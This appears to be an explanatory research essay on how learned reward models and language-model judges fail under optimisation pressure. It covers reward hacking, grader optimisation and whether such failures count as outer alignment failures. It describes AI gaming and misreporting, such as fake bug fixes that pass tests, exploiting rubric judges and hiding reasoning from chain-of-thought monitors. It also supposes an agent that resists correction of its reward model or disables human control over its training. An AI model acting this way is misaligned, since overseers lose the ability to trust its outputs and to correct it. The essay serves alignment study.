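# Adversarial Robustness of Learned Reward Models and Judges as an Outer Alignment Problem

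## Reward models, judges and optimisation against them

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, with higher scores meant for outputs that people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other systems on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as summarizing a text or giving medical advice. They also train with general language models that read an output and return a grade. Both are judges, meaning learned systems whose evaluations developers use to train AI systems or to select or approve their outputs or plans. A judge's score is a proxy score because it stands in for true value, which is how good the output is by the designers' intended standard. True value is usually too expensive to measure more than occasionally.

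A system optimised to score well can drift towards outputs that its judge mistakenly rates highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. How easily this happens depends on how developers build the judge and use its scores.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers, because picking the better of two answers is quicker than writing an ideal one. A language model writes two answers to one prompt and an annotator marks the better one. The annotator is often a person, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the labels may also come from a carefully prompted language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and an AI judgement less than a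 cent. Its rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is probably the worse defect under heavy optimisation because, unlike noise, it doesn't tend to average out over many pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the scores of two answers to the probability that an annotator picks one over the other:

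P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the annotator picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training lowers A's score and raises B's by much more. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

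A score has no fixed meaning by itself under this procedure, because adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The pairs also provide little information about answers unlike any that the annotators saw. The network still scores those answers, but only by extrapolating, and optimisation tends to lead to them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge without any training on pairs. The prompt for MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chatbots, tells the model to act as an impartial judge, to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on, to disregard their order and length, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. (Whether the model manages to disregard length is another matter.)

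For training, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. The textbook reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five mysterious artifacts. Some criteria can be checked almost mechanically, such as whether there are exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods. Others, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity, require considerable interpretation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores.

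Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a rubric reward with yes-or-no verdicts. The reward adds the absolute weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the total absolute weight to give a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has an essential fact (weight 5), an explanation of that fact (weight 3) and a common error (weight −2). An answer that states the fact, leaves out the explanation and avoids the error earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge mistakes a vague allusion for the explanation, the same answer earns 1.0, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish this score from one earned by an answer that does explain the fact.

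A rubric makes the proxy easier to read, but it is still a proxy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, varied the model that applied it, and found that the choice of judge meaningfully changed the resulting policy (the model trained on the judge's scores). The working objective is therefore the rubric as one particular model applies it.

Such judges are now used to train large models. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for code and logic, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and, for tasks without a mechanical check, a reasoning model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Rubrics have also spread beyond written answers. Shan and Shao tabulate 19 rubric-guided methods, including some for agents, audio and models that work with images.

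A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, regardless of whether the step leads anywhere useful. How the step scores are combined affects how a policy can exploit them. Four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95 have a mean of about 0.78 and a minimum of 0.30. If the overall score is the mean, a policy can raise it to 0.88 by adding six trivially correct steps at 0.95 each, without fixing the bad step. If it is the minimum, adding steps doesn't help, but a single mistakenly high score for the bad step would raise the overall score a great deal.

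### Where the optimisation pressure comes from

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for a high proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats, often for thousands of batches, and each batch starts with the policy as updated by the previous one.

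Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The developer or the product samples n answers to a prompt, scores them with the judge and keeps the highest-scoring one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In rejection sampling, a similar method, developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, usually after sampling ten to thirty or more per prompt.

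An agent's own planning can also put optimisation pressure on a judge. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes planning algorithms as searches through possible plans for those that do well by some objective. If a learned judge supplies that objective, the search favours plans the judge overrates as well as plans that are good. This can happen after training, within a single decision, and a better planner can submit more candidate plans to the judge.

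### Measuring the pressure: KL divergence

Researchers mostly use KL divergence as a common measure of how far this selection has moved a policy. For each output sampled from the optimised policy, they calculate the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the optimised policy often produces outputs that the starting policy almost never would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

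For best-of-n sampling there is a simple bound. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. At 5.9 nats, a typical selected output is several hundred times as probable under the best-of-1,000 procedure as under the original model. The growth is slow: going from a thousand samples to a million adds only another 6.9 nats to the bound.

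Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though much of the literature had treated it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), however many samples one draws. The expression is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as is usual for long texts and moderate n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound.

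KL divergence also serves as a brake. A policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, so developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximise

expected score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the brake. The policy that maximises this quantity has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues give: multiply each output's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescale. The exponential shows what a judge's error is worth. Take two answers that are equally good and were equally probable at the start, and let the judge overrate one of them by 3 points. With β at 3, the optimal policy produces the overrated answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.5 it does so about 400 times as often. A stronger penalty shrinks the distortion and never removes it.

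*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, describing the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. It also notes that some recent large training runs drop the penalty. However, one of those runs used rule-based rewards, so its success is little evidence that a learned score would be safe without the penalty.

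Beyond some amount of optimisation, the proxy score may keep rising while true value falls. This is called overoptimisation, and experimenters have measured it in many settings. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn high proxy scores on new prompts too, because the score no longer reflects what it was supposed to measure.

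### Adversarial inputs without an adversary

An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs that make a judge err. The idea comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and changed every pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to the eye, but the network now classified it as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces this case.

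Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network of this kind behaves largely like a weighted sum of its inputs. If each input shifts slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts move the sum the same way. With 150,000 pixel values, a shift of 0.007 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the sum moves by 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a classifier can withstand a lot of noise and still fail against a directed search. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because the classifiers perform well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that rarely occur in it.

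This mechanism requires only a search guided by information about what raises the score, and ordinary training is such a search. Some of a policy's answers will score higher than they deserve because of an error in the judge. Training makes those answers more probable, so the next batch contains more of them and more variations on them, and the variations that best exploit the error score highest in turn. This can happen without ill will, and neither the developers nor the policy need to know about the error. Training is a weaker attack than the one on the panda in that it usually uses only the scores of its own samples and not the judge's internal gradients, but it is stronger in that it isn't restricted to changes too small to see.

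Mahmoud and colleagues observed this process in an experiment where nobody was trying to attack the judge. They trained a small language model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, to grade its answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, they had a panel of three much stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits, by rubric weight, early in training and 65% late in training. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error across their runs was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The panel also consists of models and can be wrong, but its agreement with human graders is within the range of the graders' agreement with one another.

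### What kind of failure this is

Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" to mean the match between a system's training objective and what its developers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the trained system's own objective, if it has one, and the training objective. A judge that gives high scores to bad outputs looks like a defect in the training objective, and therefore an outer alignment failure, though researchers dispute that reading.

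Fooling a judge also differs from tampering with the system that records its score. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool the people judging it by placing its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolutionary search, once tampered with a test by deleting the file of correct outputs used to check its results. This would have worked however good the comparison was. A more accurate judge helps against fooling, while protection against tampering comes from access controls on files, logs and reward channels. An instruction to a language-model judge to award full marks, placed inside an answer, is a borderline case, but it counts as fooling because it reaches the judge through the input the judge is supposed to read.

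There are several kinds of evidence on how far judges fail under optimisation pressure, and they are not interchangeable. Conceptual arguments can show which part of a design a failure belongs to, and therefore what sort of remedy could work. Proofs establish what must happen to true value if their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can track proxy score and true value together, but often only by using a larger reward model, the gold reward model, to stand in for true value. Deliberate attacks on released judges show that bad inputs exist and how much effort it takes to find them, but not whether training would arrive at the same inputs. Reports from real training runs show whether it does, usually without a clean measurement of what was lost. Studies of human evaluators bear on whether people would notice the failures. Work on the concepts inside judges, and on judges that assess the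 state of the world instead of its appearance, tests whether a better-built judge would resist pressure that makes present ones fail.

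## Is a fooled judge an outer alignment failure?

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to fix bugs. Programmers compare pairs of patches, and the company trains a judge on their choices. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write patches that the judge scores highly. After release, customers notice that some patches don't fix the bug but pass the tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

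The fault could lie in four places. Perhaps the programmers checked only whether the tests passed, so they preferred fake fixes themselves and the judge accurately learned that preference (bad labels). Or they never preferred a fake fix, but hardly any came up among the patches they compared, and the judge gave fake fixes high scores by extrapolating from tidy code and passing tests (bad extrapolation). Or the judge may have scored fake fixes correctly throughout, while the assistant learned to aim for passing tests and the training tasks gave it no chance to achieve this by cheating (a wrong aim). Or perhaps the company trained the assistant on projects with thorough tests, where the smallest passing patch was a real fix, and customers then used it on projects with thin tests, where the smallest passing patch handles only the tested inputs (a changed setting).

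Bad labels are an outer alignment failure under any of the usual definitions, and a wrong aim is nearly always an inner alignment failure. The disputed case is bad extrapolation, where the programmers' labels were right and the assistant did what the score rewarded.

### Sorting the faults

Evan Hubinger explained the distinction in terms of a single loss function on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). The coding assistant's developers have two loss functions, one that penalises the judge for disagreeing with the programmers and one that rewards the assistant for a high score from the judge.

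*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a stricter definition. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if it would do nothing people judge bad or dangerous when perfectly pursuing the aim its behaviour reveals. Inner alignment applies only to a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and it compares that objective with the one used in training. For other models, the matching property is objective robustness.

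If the objective is the judge's score, bad extrapolation is clearly an outer failure, because a perfectly trained assistant would produce fake fixes wherever the judge overrates them. But the definition also applies to the judge's own training, where the objective is agreement with the programmers. The programmers are right, so with infinite data the judge would learn to score fake fixes correctly. That objective is sound. The judge makes mistakes because it had too few examples, and the definition's assumption of infinite data removes that shortage.

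*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a test that developers could run, which is to score the bad behaviour with the original reward function. If the model acted competently, a high score means the failure is outer and a low score means it is inner. If the model acted incompetently, its capabilities failed to generalise and its aims aren't in question. The test is easy to run on the coding assistant, because the judge is a network that returns a score for any patch. It is harder when the reward came directly from people, because nobody knows how they would have scored a situation that never arose. The test is also odd, because a score that the judge never gave during training had no effect on the assistant's weights and so can't have caused the behaviour.

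The same article therefore offers a second version, based on causes. A failure is outer if it came mainly from wrong rewards in training, and inner if it came mainly from the network's inductive biases, its tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another. If correcting a few rewards would have prevented the fake fixes, the failure is clearly outer.

| Fault | Hubinger's 2020 definition | Rescore the bad patches with the old judge | Look for the cause |
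|---|---|---|---|
| Bad labels | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Bad extrapolation | Outer for the assistant, but not for the judge | Outer | Outer if the assistant earned undeserved scores in training, otherwise unclear |
| Wrong aim | Inner, or a lack of objective robustness | Inner | Inner, unless a few corrected rewards would have prevented it |
| Changed setting | Outer if the judge would overrate the new patches, otherwise a robustness failure | Outer if the score is high, inner if it is low | Mostly inner |

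The "unclear" entry matters because the two tests can give different results. Suppose every reward the assistant received in training was correct, and it produced its first fake fix only after release, by working out what the judge would accept. This counts as an outer failure under rescoring, even though the causal test identifies no incorrect reward that led to it.

Definitions also differ on tampering. A reply in *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?* counts even a security hole in the training software as an outer alignment failure, on the grounds that the ways of hacking a loss function are part of its specification. *Outer vs inner misalignment* treats tampering as a separate category. That seems more useful here, because tampering and fooling the judge need different remedies.

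A description of an incident often doesn't contain enough information to classify it. If the assistant in the coding story had known it was in training and written honest patches there to avoid correction, the patches and scores would be the same, but the case would look like what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model serves the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Confidently calling the original story an outer failure therefore requires guessing the assistant's motives.

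### A perfect signal and a flawed copy

The case for treating bad extrapolation as a problem in its own right assumes that people can give a perfect reward signal, but that doing so at every training step is impractical. The developers therefore train a reward model on that signal alongside the agent. The agent has no hidden goal and tries to maximise the reward model's output. If the reward model copied the signal exactly, alignment would be solved by assumption. But suppose it errs on some situations unlike those in its training data.

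An agent that can plan can find action sequences with high predicted scores without having tried them. In principle, it could read the reward model's weights, use gradient descent to find the states with the most extreme scores, and then work out how to bring those states about. Few agents would do exactly this, but it illustrates what very competent maximisation of a learned score could involve. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they adjust an image to maximise a classifier's "dog" output. The resulting image has dog-like features but is not a picture of a dog.

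This happens because ordinary situations are a tiny part of the reward model's possible inputs. A function that fits them will probably give an even higher output for some other input, and the agent needs to find only one. This isn't certain, because the network's architecture and training constrain how it extrapolates. But high average accuracy can't rule it out, since the outcome depends on the highest-scoring state the agent can reach. The reward model therefore has to be robust to more than small changes to familiar inputs, like those made to the panda photograph.

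The amount of harm depends on how far that state is from the ones people want. A reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere might do little harm. More capable reward models may also be robust enough without special effort, which is consistent with the argument. But the argument does mean that we can't infer that a correct signal and a sincere agent are together enough.

The obvious fixes mostly move the problem elsewhere. Developers could penalise situations unlike any in the data, since novel situations should be easier to detect than to judge. But the novelty detector then has to withstand the same search as the reward model. The penalty also gives the agent a goal nobody wanted, so a sufficiently capable agent might try to keep the world from changing. Averaging several reward models leaves any error they share, and using their lowest score amounts to another penalty on novelty. A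 strong preference for familiar action sequences, of which the KL penalty is a mild example, can be made safer by making it stricter, but the agent then does less and less.

### Whether fresh labels arrive in time

The standard defence is to keep labelling. When the policy finds a flaw in the judge, the overrated outputs appear among the samples that people review. People mark them down, the developers retrain the judge, and the policy moves on to another flaw. After enough rounds, few serious flaws should remain. On this view, robustness affects only sample efficiency, because a less robust judge just needs more rounds of labelling.

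This is a good defence while a chatbot is in training. Suppose fake fixes start as 0.1% of the coding assistant's patches and their share doubles every 50 updates. They will make up more than half of all patches after about 450 updates. If the company collects new labels every 1,000 updates, the assistant will spend much of the interval learning to cheat. That wastes computing power and may leave habits that take some effort to remove, but no customer has received a patch yet, and labellers will find plenty of fake fixes to mark down in the next round.

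The defence assumes that people recognise the flaw when they see it, and that the flawed output turns up as a sample before it does damage. The second assumption can fail for a planning agent. If the agent finds its plan using its own model of the world, people may have no earlier, milder attempt to label before the agent carries out the plan. Such an agent may also foresee that people will later correct the reward model, and that the corrected model would give its preferred outcome a low score. Because the current model scores that outcome highly, the agent would then have an incentive to prevent the correction.

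The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that even when labellers keep supplying new labels, the policy may find flaws in the reward model faster than they can correct them, or learn to trick the labellers. Giving labellers an AI assistant helps them avoid being tricked, but not when the same input fools both them and the assistant.

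*Outer vs inner misalignment* considers two ways a capable system might respond to correction. It might learn quickly from a few penalties and stop misbehaving, or it might change its beliefs more readily than its goals, so that a penalty teaches it only that people tend to catch this sort of misbehaviour. Following the researcher Paul Christiano, the article says the value of continued feedback depends on the stakes. Good feedback can interrupt a catastrophe that needs many steps of misbehaviour, but even very good feedback probably comes too late if a handful of steps is enough, for instance because the policy can quickly disable human control over its training.

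So the argument about fresh labels depends largely on where the errors happen. An error inside a training sandbox does little harm and produces useful data. The same error by an agent with access to payment systems or its own training code may do significant harm and leave no chance to review it.

### What turns on the label

A simple objection to calling any of this an outer failure is that the reward signal was, by assumption, perfect, and the reward model learned it imperfectly. That is an inner alignment failure, or something very like one, in the training of the reward model. One can also treat the policy and the reward model as a single system trained on a perfect signal. In that case the whole system generalised badly, which is again an inner failure.

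The objection classifies the failure correctly, with one small correction. Under Hubinger's 2020 definitions, a reward model that does no search of its own can lack robustness but can't be inner misaligned. The objection is also a better guide to improving the judge. Someone who hears "outer failure" may spend money on more careful labels, but here the labels were already perfect. The judge needs more varied examples, especially of the strange outputs that optimisation produces, or an architecture that extrapolates better.

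*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* provides evidence that this fault occurs in practice. Reward models that performed similarly on ordinary data scored policy outputs very differently, and the differences carried over into policies trained on those reward models. The random seed used in pretraining, an arbitrary number that sets things like a network's initial weights, strongly influenced the results. Two reward models that disagree sharply about the same output can't both be right, and a random seed contains no information about what people want. It isn't clear that better-quality labels of the same kind would have distinguished these reward models.

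For deciding how to train the policy, though, "outer" is the more useful label. If a policy pursues something other than its score, the remedy is to make it pursue the score more faithfully. With a flawed judge, that makes things worse, because the more exactly the policy maximises the score, the more of the judge's errors it finds. A developer needs to know which problem they have when deciding whether to train for another thousand steps or give an agent a better planner.

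Bad extrapolation is therefore best described as a generalisation failure in the judge and an outer alignment failure for any system developers train on that judge. These descriptions are compatible because they refer to different training runs. The terms may be more useful for planning work than for classifying accidents. Developers can use them to ask how they will get good feedback and how they will find the situations where a system trained on good feedback still acts badly.

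Others reject the division altogether. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises an essay by Alex Turner against the common strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI with it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner thinks each step either creates a serious, avoidable problem or makes an unnecessary assumption. A fallible judge does the most damage at the third step, where the AI is meant to care only about the objective.

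### An actor that wants a high grade

Suppose an AI system has an actor that proposes plans for making diamonds and a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The division into outer and inner alignment seems to suit this design well. Developers would solve the outer problem by building a good enough grader, and the inner problem by getting the actor to aim for the plans that the grader rates highest.

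Suppose the designers solve the inner problem completely, so that the actor wants only high grades. It cares about diamonds only where they raise the grade, and if some plan would get an enormous grade without producing any diamonds, the actor will look for that plan. This design is called grader optimisation. The objection to it is that perfect inner alignment makes the actor search for inputs that fool the grader.

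A parable illustrates the distinction. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well (the value-child). In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (the evaluation-child). Both boys improve at first. But the evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his model of his mother's judgement, and her judgement has quirks. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve the gym teacher score slightly too high, and the boy starts spending time near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors. Eventually he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a particular angle makes his model of her return ten million, where a good day at school gets an eight or a nine. The value-child has no reason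 to look for such errors, because exploiting them wouldn't help him work hard.

This involves no tampering. The evaluation-child never touches his mother's brain, and the grader could even be hypothetical, such as Einstein rating a plan after long thought. There is also nothing wrong with grading itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but would be a grader optimiser only if the whole point were to find the plan with the highest possible fun rating.

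The difficulty also doesn't seem to depend on how complicated the goal is. Diamonds aren't hard to specify the way human values are, but a sufficiently capable actor searching over real-world plans could still fool a grader of diamond production, or of flower planting. If the trouble were mainly in specifying the goal, simple goals ought to be much safer than complicated ones. The exception is a grader that gives full marks to one listed plan and zero to all others, which offers nothing to exploit. Such a grader is little use in a planning system, though, because people build those systems to find plans they couldn't have listed.

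One possible repair is to make the grader more capable as the actor improves. This relies on checking a plan being easier than inventing it, which stops being true once the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to defeat it. Another is to penalise the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses, but this requires some way to read the actor's thoughts, and the device that reads them can also be fooled. Accepting any plan above a high threshold doesn't help if many bad plans also clear it. Quantilisation, which means picking at random from the top fraction of some ordinary distribution of plans, leaves open which distribution to use and whether its top fraction contains mostly good plans.

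One last suggestion is to use the grader only in training, to produce an agent that cares about diamonds. The case against grader optimisation does not apply to this proposal, because it concerns agents that are motivated to get a high grade. Rewards in training adjust a network's weights, and the resulting network may or may not care about rewards.

Because of this limit, the argument doesn't show whether ordinary training with a reward model is sound. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, training exploited a weak judge although nothing in the process required the model to want credit. Selection alone can produce such exploitation, so replacing evaluation-children with value-children would remove only the motivated search for exploits.

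### Agents with values of their own

The parable assumes that the value-child has exactly the values his mother wanted. But any powerful agent acts on plans that some process has strongly selected, and if that process selects for something slightly different from what people wanted, the results may be bad. The error can come from a grader or from the way values are instilled. The mother might instead end up with a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and fails them. The case for value-driven agents therefore depends on how the likely error in their values compares with the likely error in a grader.

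Critics of grader optimisation answer that an error in an agent's values differs in kind from an error in a grader. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white, would both still make diamonds if given superhuman intelligence. An agent that cares about evaluations of diamonds will make none once it finds an easier way to get a high evaluation. Small errors in a value may therefore do limited harm, while one large error anywhere in a grader is enough to cause failure. This argument is partly convincing, but it relies on examples where the imperfect value is still a value for diamonds. If training had produced a love of glitter instead, the comparison would look much less favourable.

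Another reply concerns point of view. Suppose a programmer tries to give an AI a direct desire for diamonds, but the AI's concept of a diamond is slightly broader than the programmer's. The AI finds a very easy way to make things that fit its own concept. It considers this resourceful, while the programmer sees an agent that searched for an edge case and exploited it. On this account, the conflict between the searcher and the standard remains, and only seems to disappear because we are ignoring the programmer's point of view.

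The more general question behind these exchanges is whether a safety property has to hold against the worst possible input. A public chatbot plainly needs this robustness because some users are trying to break it, but it isn't obvious who the attacker would be for an agent working alone. One view is that an agent that tries to defeat its own safeguards is already unsafe, so developers should avoid building it instead of fortifying the safeguards. The opposing view is that the agent's own search for plans acts as the attacker. One part of the agent scores outcomes and another searches for plans, and the search will find whatever the scoring overrates.

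A thought experiment tests this with "liemonds", imaginary objects that the agent's value function mistakes for diamonds. Liemonds are far easier to make, so an agent could use them to score many times higher than is possible with real diamonds. Suppose the agent learned to value diamonds in an environment without liemonds, and then entered the wider world. If its planner looks for whatever raises the value function's output, it will eventually discover liemonds, because a good optimiser finds rare high scores. Training may have taught it to avoid a few particular mistakes of this sort, but there is little reason to expect those lessons to cover new ones.

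The other side denies that a reflective agent would use its planner like that. The agent asks its planner how to get diamonds, not how to maximise the output of its value function. It then reads about geology or visits a jeweller, which teaches it about real diamonds. Liemonds come from a different process, which the agent has no reason to look into. Each real diamond it obtains also sharpens its concept of diamonds. The agent can still make mistakes. A dishonest jeweller could sell it a fake, and a value-child who reads some popular neuroscience might ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. But the agent makes these errors by accident and would like to avoid them, whereas a grader optimiser seeks them out.

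The two sides nearly agree that an agent optimises its value network's output if it consists of a world model, a value network and a tree search that picks the action with the highest estimated value. They still disagree, partly about whether capable agents will resemble that tree search or will set their own planners more ordinary goals. Human behaviour offers evidence for both views. People usually consider a handful of plans and don't hunt for thoughts that would corrupt their judgement. But they also join cults, and some who value saving lives have concluded that freezing heads for later upload into a computer would save a great many. Nothing in the evolution of human concern for others pointed to that conclusion, and people disagree about whether it is a noble extension of the value or a liemond.

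If exhaustive search over plans produces better results, developers who avoid it will lose ground to competitors who use it. Critics of grader optimisation reply that such a search is wasteful, because the agent spends effort finding inputs that fool its own standards and more effort defending against them. That seems right for a search over every possible plan, but it is less clear for moderate search, which helps both people and machines and still turns up some overrated plans.

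The reflective argument gives a reason to expect fewer errors, perhaps far fewer, from agents that care about the right things, but it doesn't provide a way to produce those agents. If developers instil the values by training against a judge, the judge's errors help shape those values, and the agent's later good intentions will serve whatever it came to care about.

### Schemes that depend on exploitable helpers

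In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* asked how many proposals for aligning AI depend on a judge or something like one. It distinguished a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. An aligned main system that outsiders can sometimes trick isn't necessarily dangerous, but if the main system can exploit a helper, that helper can't be relied on to align it. The paper gave subjective ratings to five families of proposals.

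| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
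| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper when the helper's output is the training signal, because exploitation is then part of what training rewards. Imitation creates much less incentive, since the system only has to match examples, but it also limits performance to around human level. Imitative iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model that imitates people, combines copies of it to answer harder questions, and trains a new model to imitate the group. The copies have detailed information about one another's weaknesses and a strong incentive to avoid triggering them, but a single bad answer could still spread to the other copies.

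The table rests on a pessimistic reading of the record. The paper reports no known case of a machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and withstood a well-resourced attack. Even a superhuman Go program had lost to an adversary trained to beat it. The robustness of image classifiers had improved slowly. One leading defence guaranteed 77.8% accuracy on a standard set of photographs against extremely small changes, and 54.6% against changes three times as large but still invisible to people. The best undefended classifiers scored 91.0% on unaltered photographs.

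The paper estimates a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. It sets a low bar for "solved", which a system would meet if nobody could in practice exploit it to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could always trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade. The paper therefore favours work on alignment methods that tolerate exploitable helpers over further work on robustness.

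These numbers are subjective and best read as a record of informed opinion in early 2023. Much of the evidence behind them concerns image classifiers, whose attackers usually make changes too small to see, while a policy can write any text. The table is less dated than the percentages. It ranks reinforcement learning among the riskiest approaches because training itself rewards exploitation, and that reason doesn't depend on the state of image classification.

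### Models that can reason about their graders

When this debate began, an agent that found a flaw in its reward model by reasoning was mostly hypothetical. Current language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which they can use to work out what a test or judge is likely to check. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in training runs, and predicts more of it as reinforcement learning grows and more training involves agents.

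The argument from a perfect signal and a flawed copy fits reasoning models fairly well. A policy that can't reason about its judge has to drift towards an error in the judge through many slightly overrated samples, which gives people time to notice. A reasoning model can produce a complete exploit in one attempt, and training then makes it more common. The catastrophic version of the argument also requires an agent whose first exploit does irreversible damage, but in most training a bad output can be thrown away. For such training, the defence from fresh labels is still fairly strong, provided that people can recognise bad outputs when they see them.

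It is harder to tell whether these models are doing grader optimisation. A model that reasons about how to satisfy its judge resembles the evaluation-child, at least while it works on that task. But students also think about their examiners, and most of them want more than high grades. The model may have learned a habit of checking what will count, with no general desire for high grades. To help distinguish these possibilities, developers could truthfully tell the model that a new judge with different quirks will grade its work, on a task where satisfying those quirks makes the answer worse. A model that wants high grades should switch to the new quirks at once. A model with habits learned from its old judge should keep exploiting that judge's quirks, and a model that cares about the task should ignore both sets. Mixed results seem likely, and even a clear result might not hold after more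 training.

The optimistic account of reflective agents fits deployment better than training. A deployed model doesn't usually seek out situations where its safeguards fail, so a user who isn't attacking it may never encounter most of its weaknesses. Good values offer less protection during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has values that oppose fake fixes and writes one only once in a thousand attempts. If the judge scores that one above the honest patches, the update makes fake fixes more likely regardless of the model's values. Good values make the exploit rarer, which may delay this process for a long time, but the reward still favors the exploit when it occurs.

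Adding more judges doesn't change this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) considers a developer who supplements a rigid automatic checker with a reward model and a monitor that reads the policy's chain of thought. According to the article, the combination should catch a lot of obvious cheating, because learned models are far more flexible than hard-coded checks. But the policy now maximises the combined output of all three, which is a new reward function with its own flaws. The reward model may generalise wrongly, and the monitor may miss reasoning that the policy has obscured or hidden in innocent-looking text. The article treats this as the old problem of an imperfect reward, though one can also describe the policy as an adversary of the monitor.

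A developer can keep the monitor out of the reward and use it only to raise alarms, which removes the direct pressure to fool it. Some pressure remains if developers act on the alarms. FAR.AI's analysis made this point about auditing tools in general: when developers use a tool's results to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings, they select for runs that the tool passes, including runs with faults it can't detect.

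## What can be proved about optimising an imperfect score

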